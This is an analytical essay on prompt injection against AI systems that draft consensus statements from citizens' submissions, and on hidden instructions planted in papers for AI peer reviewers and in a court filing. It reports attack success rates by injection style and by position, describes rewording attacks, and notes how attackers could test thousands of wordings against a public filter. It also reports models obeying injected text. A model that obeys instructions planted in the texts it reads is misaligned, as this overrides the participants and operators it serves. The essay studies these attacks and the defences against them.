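A model might write a fair statement when all the submissions are ordinary opinions, but follow the last instruction it finds if any submission contains one. Every participant then has a dominant strategy, which is to tell the model to write her favourite statement. She gets that statement if nobody further down the list gives an instruction, and if somebody does, nothing she could have written would have changed the result.

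When everybody follows this strategy, the last participant gets her favourite statement. She is the dictator who, by Gibbard's theorem on game forms, must exist when everyone has a dominant strategy. Nobody has a reason to misstate what she wants, but the aggregator no longer searches for common ground. Shuffling the submissions would only make the choice of dictator random.

Real models follow injected instructions only some of the time, and after a failed attempt the system may ignore the attacker's submission entirely. Suppose a resident values her favourite statement at 1, the statement she would get by writing honestly at 0.8, and the one she would get if the system discarded her text at 0.7. She then gains by giving an instruction only if it works more than a third of the time.

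### How often an injected text works

In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments, at first with three small models. The latest version of the study, a chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), covers seven models, including LLaMA 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-4.1 Nano.

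The test used 62 yes-or-no policy questions. Each model wrote a consensus statement from a group's genuine opinions, then wrote another after the researchers replaced one opinion with an injected text. A classifier labelled every statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. The researchers kept only cases where the original statement matched the majority view, which left 35,521 pairs of statements to compare.

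Some injected texts argued for the policy and others against it. The table gives the percentage of statements that moved to the side the attacker wanted.

| Original statement | Injected text for the policy | Injected text against the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| On the opposite side | 58% | 35.3% |

Ambiguous statements were easier to change than clear ones in all seven models. This is a problem for mediation, because evenly divided groups need it most.

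Of the five styles of injected text, direct orders and instructions to declare agreement impossible worked better than emotional appeals, invented experts or invented statistics. In the earlier version of the study, the two most effective styles succeeded 35 to 52 per cent of the time, while emotional appeals and invented statistics succeeded 25 to 32 per cent.

The researchers compared the changes caused by the attacks with British parties' manifestos and found that, in nearly all the models, attacks worked better when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing parties that support independence. In the earlier version, the success rate for LLaMA was between 41 and nearly 80 per cent for unionist and socially conservative parties, and generally below 27 per cent for the others. The statements might therefore favour right-wing unionist positions even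 if every camp tried to cheat equally often.

Larger groups gave only partial protection. Gudiño and colleagues repeated the test with statements by candidates for the Swiss parliament, in groups of 5 to 40 texts. A single injected text still changed some results with more than 30 contributors.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the instructions, because each attack also removed a genuine opinion. If a group of five favours a policy by three to two, replacing one supporter's text with an ordinary objection reverses the majority without any injection. Separating the two effects would require another comparison, with a plain opinion on the attacker's side in place of the injected text.

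### A filter, structured records and further training

Gudiño-Rosero tested a three-layer defence on LLaMA 3.1 8B. A separate model, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, checked each submission against a written policy, and the system replaced any that violated the policy with a note that an opinion had been deleted. This filter caught 99.31 per cent of the injected texts and flagged none of the genuine opinions.

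The system then converted the remaining opinions into structured records. A classifier recorded whether each participant agreed, disagreed or was ambiguous, and another model summarised the participant's reasons in bullet points, so LLaMA never saw the original wording. Finally, reinforcement learning trained LLaMA to list every participant's stance and count the stances before writing a statement that followed the majority.

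| Defence | Statements that changed position under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Filter | 47.7% |
| Filter and structured records | 41.6% |
| Filter, structured records and further training | 20.2% |

The filter removed almost every injected text, but the share of changed statements fell by only about ten percentage points, so obedience to instructions can't explain most of the remaining changes. Gudiño-Rosero adjusted the majority for the deleted participant, so the most likely explanation is that small models are bad at weighing opinions. In the earlier version of the study, 63 per cent of LLaMA's statements failed to match the group's overall position even without an attack. Training the model to count brought the biggest improvement. Giving it a calculator instead left the rate at 29.6 per cent.

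Under the trained model's counting rule, when the number of opinions is odd, the statement agrees with the policy if more than half of the participants do, disagrees if more than half disagree, and is otherwise ambiguous. This is the median on a scale with three positions, so a participant who supports the policy, and prefers an ambiguous statement to one that opposes it, can't gain by misstating her stance. The thesis doesn't discuss this property. However, participants can still slant the reasons in the records, which the model uses to build its arguments.

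The complete defence also changed the position of about 15 per cent of statements when there was no attack. The earlier version reported attack success rates of at most 1.9 per cent with all three layers in place, but it left out ambiguous statements, which are the easiest to change.

### Where the filter might fail

The researchers tested the filter on 753 genuine opinions and found no errors. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, which would mean deleting up to 40 honest submissions in a consultation with 10,000 residents.

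They also wrote the injected texts themselves, in ordinary language, and did not adapt them to the filter. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any detector once it is public and look for texts that pass it. An attacker with a copy of the detector could test thousands of wordings before submitting one.

A deeper difficulty is that the filter's policy forbids requests about how the AI should respond, yet participants have good reasons to say what they want the statement to contain. A resident who writes "the statement should mention night nurses" is both giving an opinion about the outcome and making such a request. The study covered only participants' first opinions. When they criticise a draft, nearly everything they write asks the model to change something, so a filter would have to separate legitimate requests from illegitimate ones. The policy also tells participants not to mention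 AI, which would be awkward if the question were about regulating AI.

### Stronger models and real cases

There appears to be no comparable test of a consensus system built on a leading 2026 model. The nearest evidence comes from peer review, where some scientists use language models to assess papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 conference papers containing a hidden instruction to review them favourably. The font showed human readers harmless words where software extracted the instruction.

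The instruction raised the scores of 76 per cent of the papers that Gemini 3 Flash had originally scored below 8 out of 10, but only 9.5 per cent of those that GPT-5.4 had scored below 8. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also fairly resistant, at 9 to 13 per cent depending on the conference. Newer models weren't always more resistant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model tested, raised its scores for at least 73 per cent of such papers at every conference.

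The instruction's position also mattered. For one conference, Gemini 3 Flash raised the scores of 73 per cent of these papers when the instruction came at the beginning and 91 per cent when it came at the end. If consensus systems behave similarly, shuffling the submissions would at least stop an attacker from choosing the most effective position.

Resisting an instruction is also different from noticing it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added manipulative text to 50 rejected papers, and their own review system detected it in only eight.

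People have already submitted documents containing instructions to AI models outside the laboratory. *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a study that contained instructions to an AI reviewer. The study's authors confirmed inserting them, according to *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026). In August, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reported that a litigant had hidden text in a court document instructing any AI model that read it to take their side. The technology blog Techdirt reported that the litigant responded to being caught by hiding more text.

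Institutions can punish people who try to instruct the model, because the text survives as evidence and they know who submitted it. One of the conferences in the study by Li and colleagues now treats hidden instructions as research misconduct. A town could publish all the submissions afterwards and exclude anyone who had tried to instruct the model. This would deter fewer people if participants were anonymous, and it would not stop people from misstating their opinions.

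### Influence through wording alone

A participant can also phrase a true opinion in whatever way the model responds to best, which falls between giving a false opinion and giving the model an instruction. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) describes an attack that only rewords a paper's abstract and leaves the science unchanged. It succeeded about 38 per cent of the time, and more than half the time when the original review had recommended rejection. Average scores rose by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini. The rewording took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper.

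In tests by Li and colleagues, hidden instructions never got GPT-5.4 mini to raise a low-scoring paper to 8 or above. A model can therefore ignore hidden instructions and still respond to style. If the same is true of consensus statements, two residents with identical views could have different amounts of influence because one of them had a chatbot polish her submission. A filter would be unlikely to flag her text, since it would contain neither an instruction nor a lie.

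### Why a perfect filter would not be enough

A filter that removed every instruction and nothing else would limit what participants could submit, but Gibbard's theorem holds for any set of allowed texts. If the theorem's other conditions were met, at least one participant would still lack a dominant strategy.

The filter also could not catch the false opinions that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem predicts. Someone with different preferences would submit the same texts sincerely, so a filter that never deletes a sincere opinion must let them all through.

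A strategyproof rule needs a model that reads submissions without letting participants instruct it to break the rule. The median aggregator can meet this requirement even if the model is imperfect, provided that the model reads each submission separately and the software accepts only one position on the scale as its output. An injected instruction can then at most make the model return a position the participant chose. She could have submitted that position openly, and under the median no position serves her better than her true one.

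That protection disappears if the model reads all the submissions in one prompt, and it weakens if the reader passes on reasons as well as a position. Gudiño-Rosero points out that an attack might survive the conversion into structured records and reach the model that writes the statement.

Instructions can also affect the result through AI delegates. Delegates on the HABERMOLT platform can read one another's opinions, so an instruction in a single opinion could reach dozens of them and change the rankings they submit for their users. The Schulze method would then count those rankings correctly, so checking the count would not reveal the manipulation.
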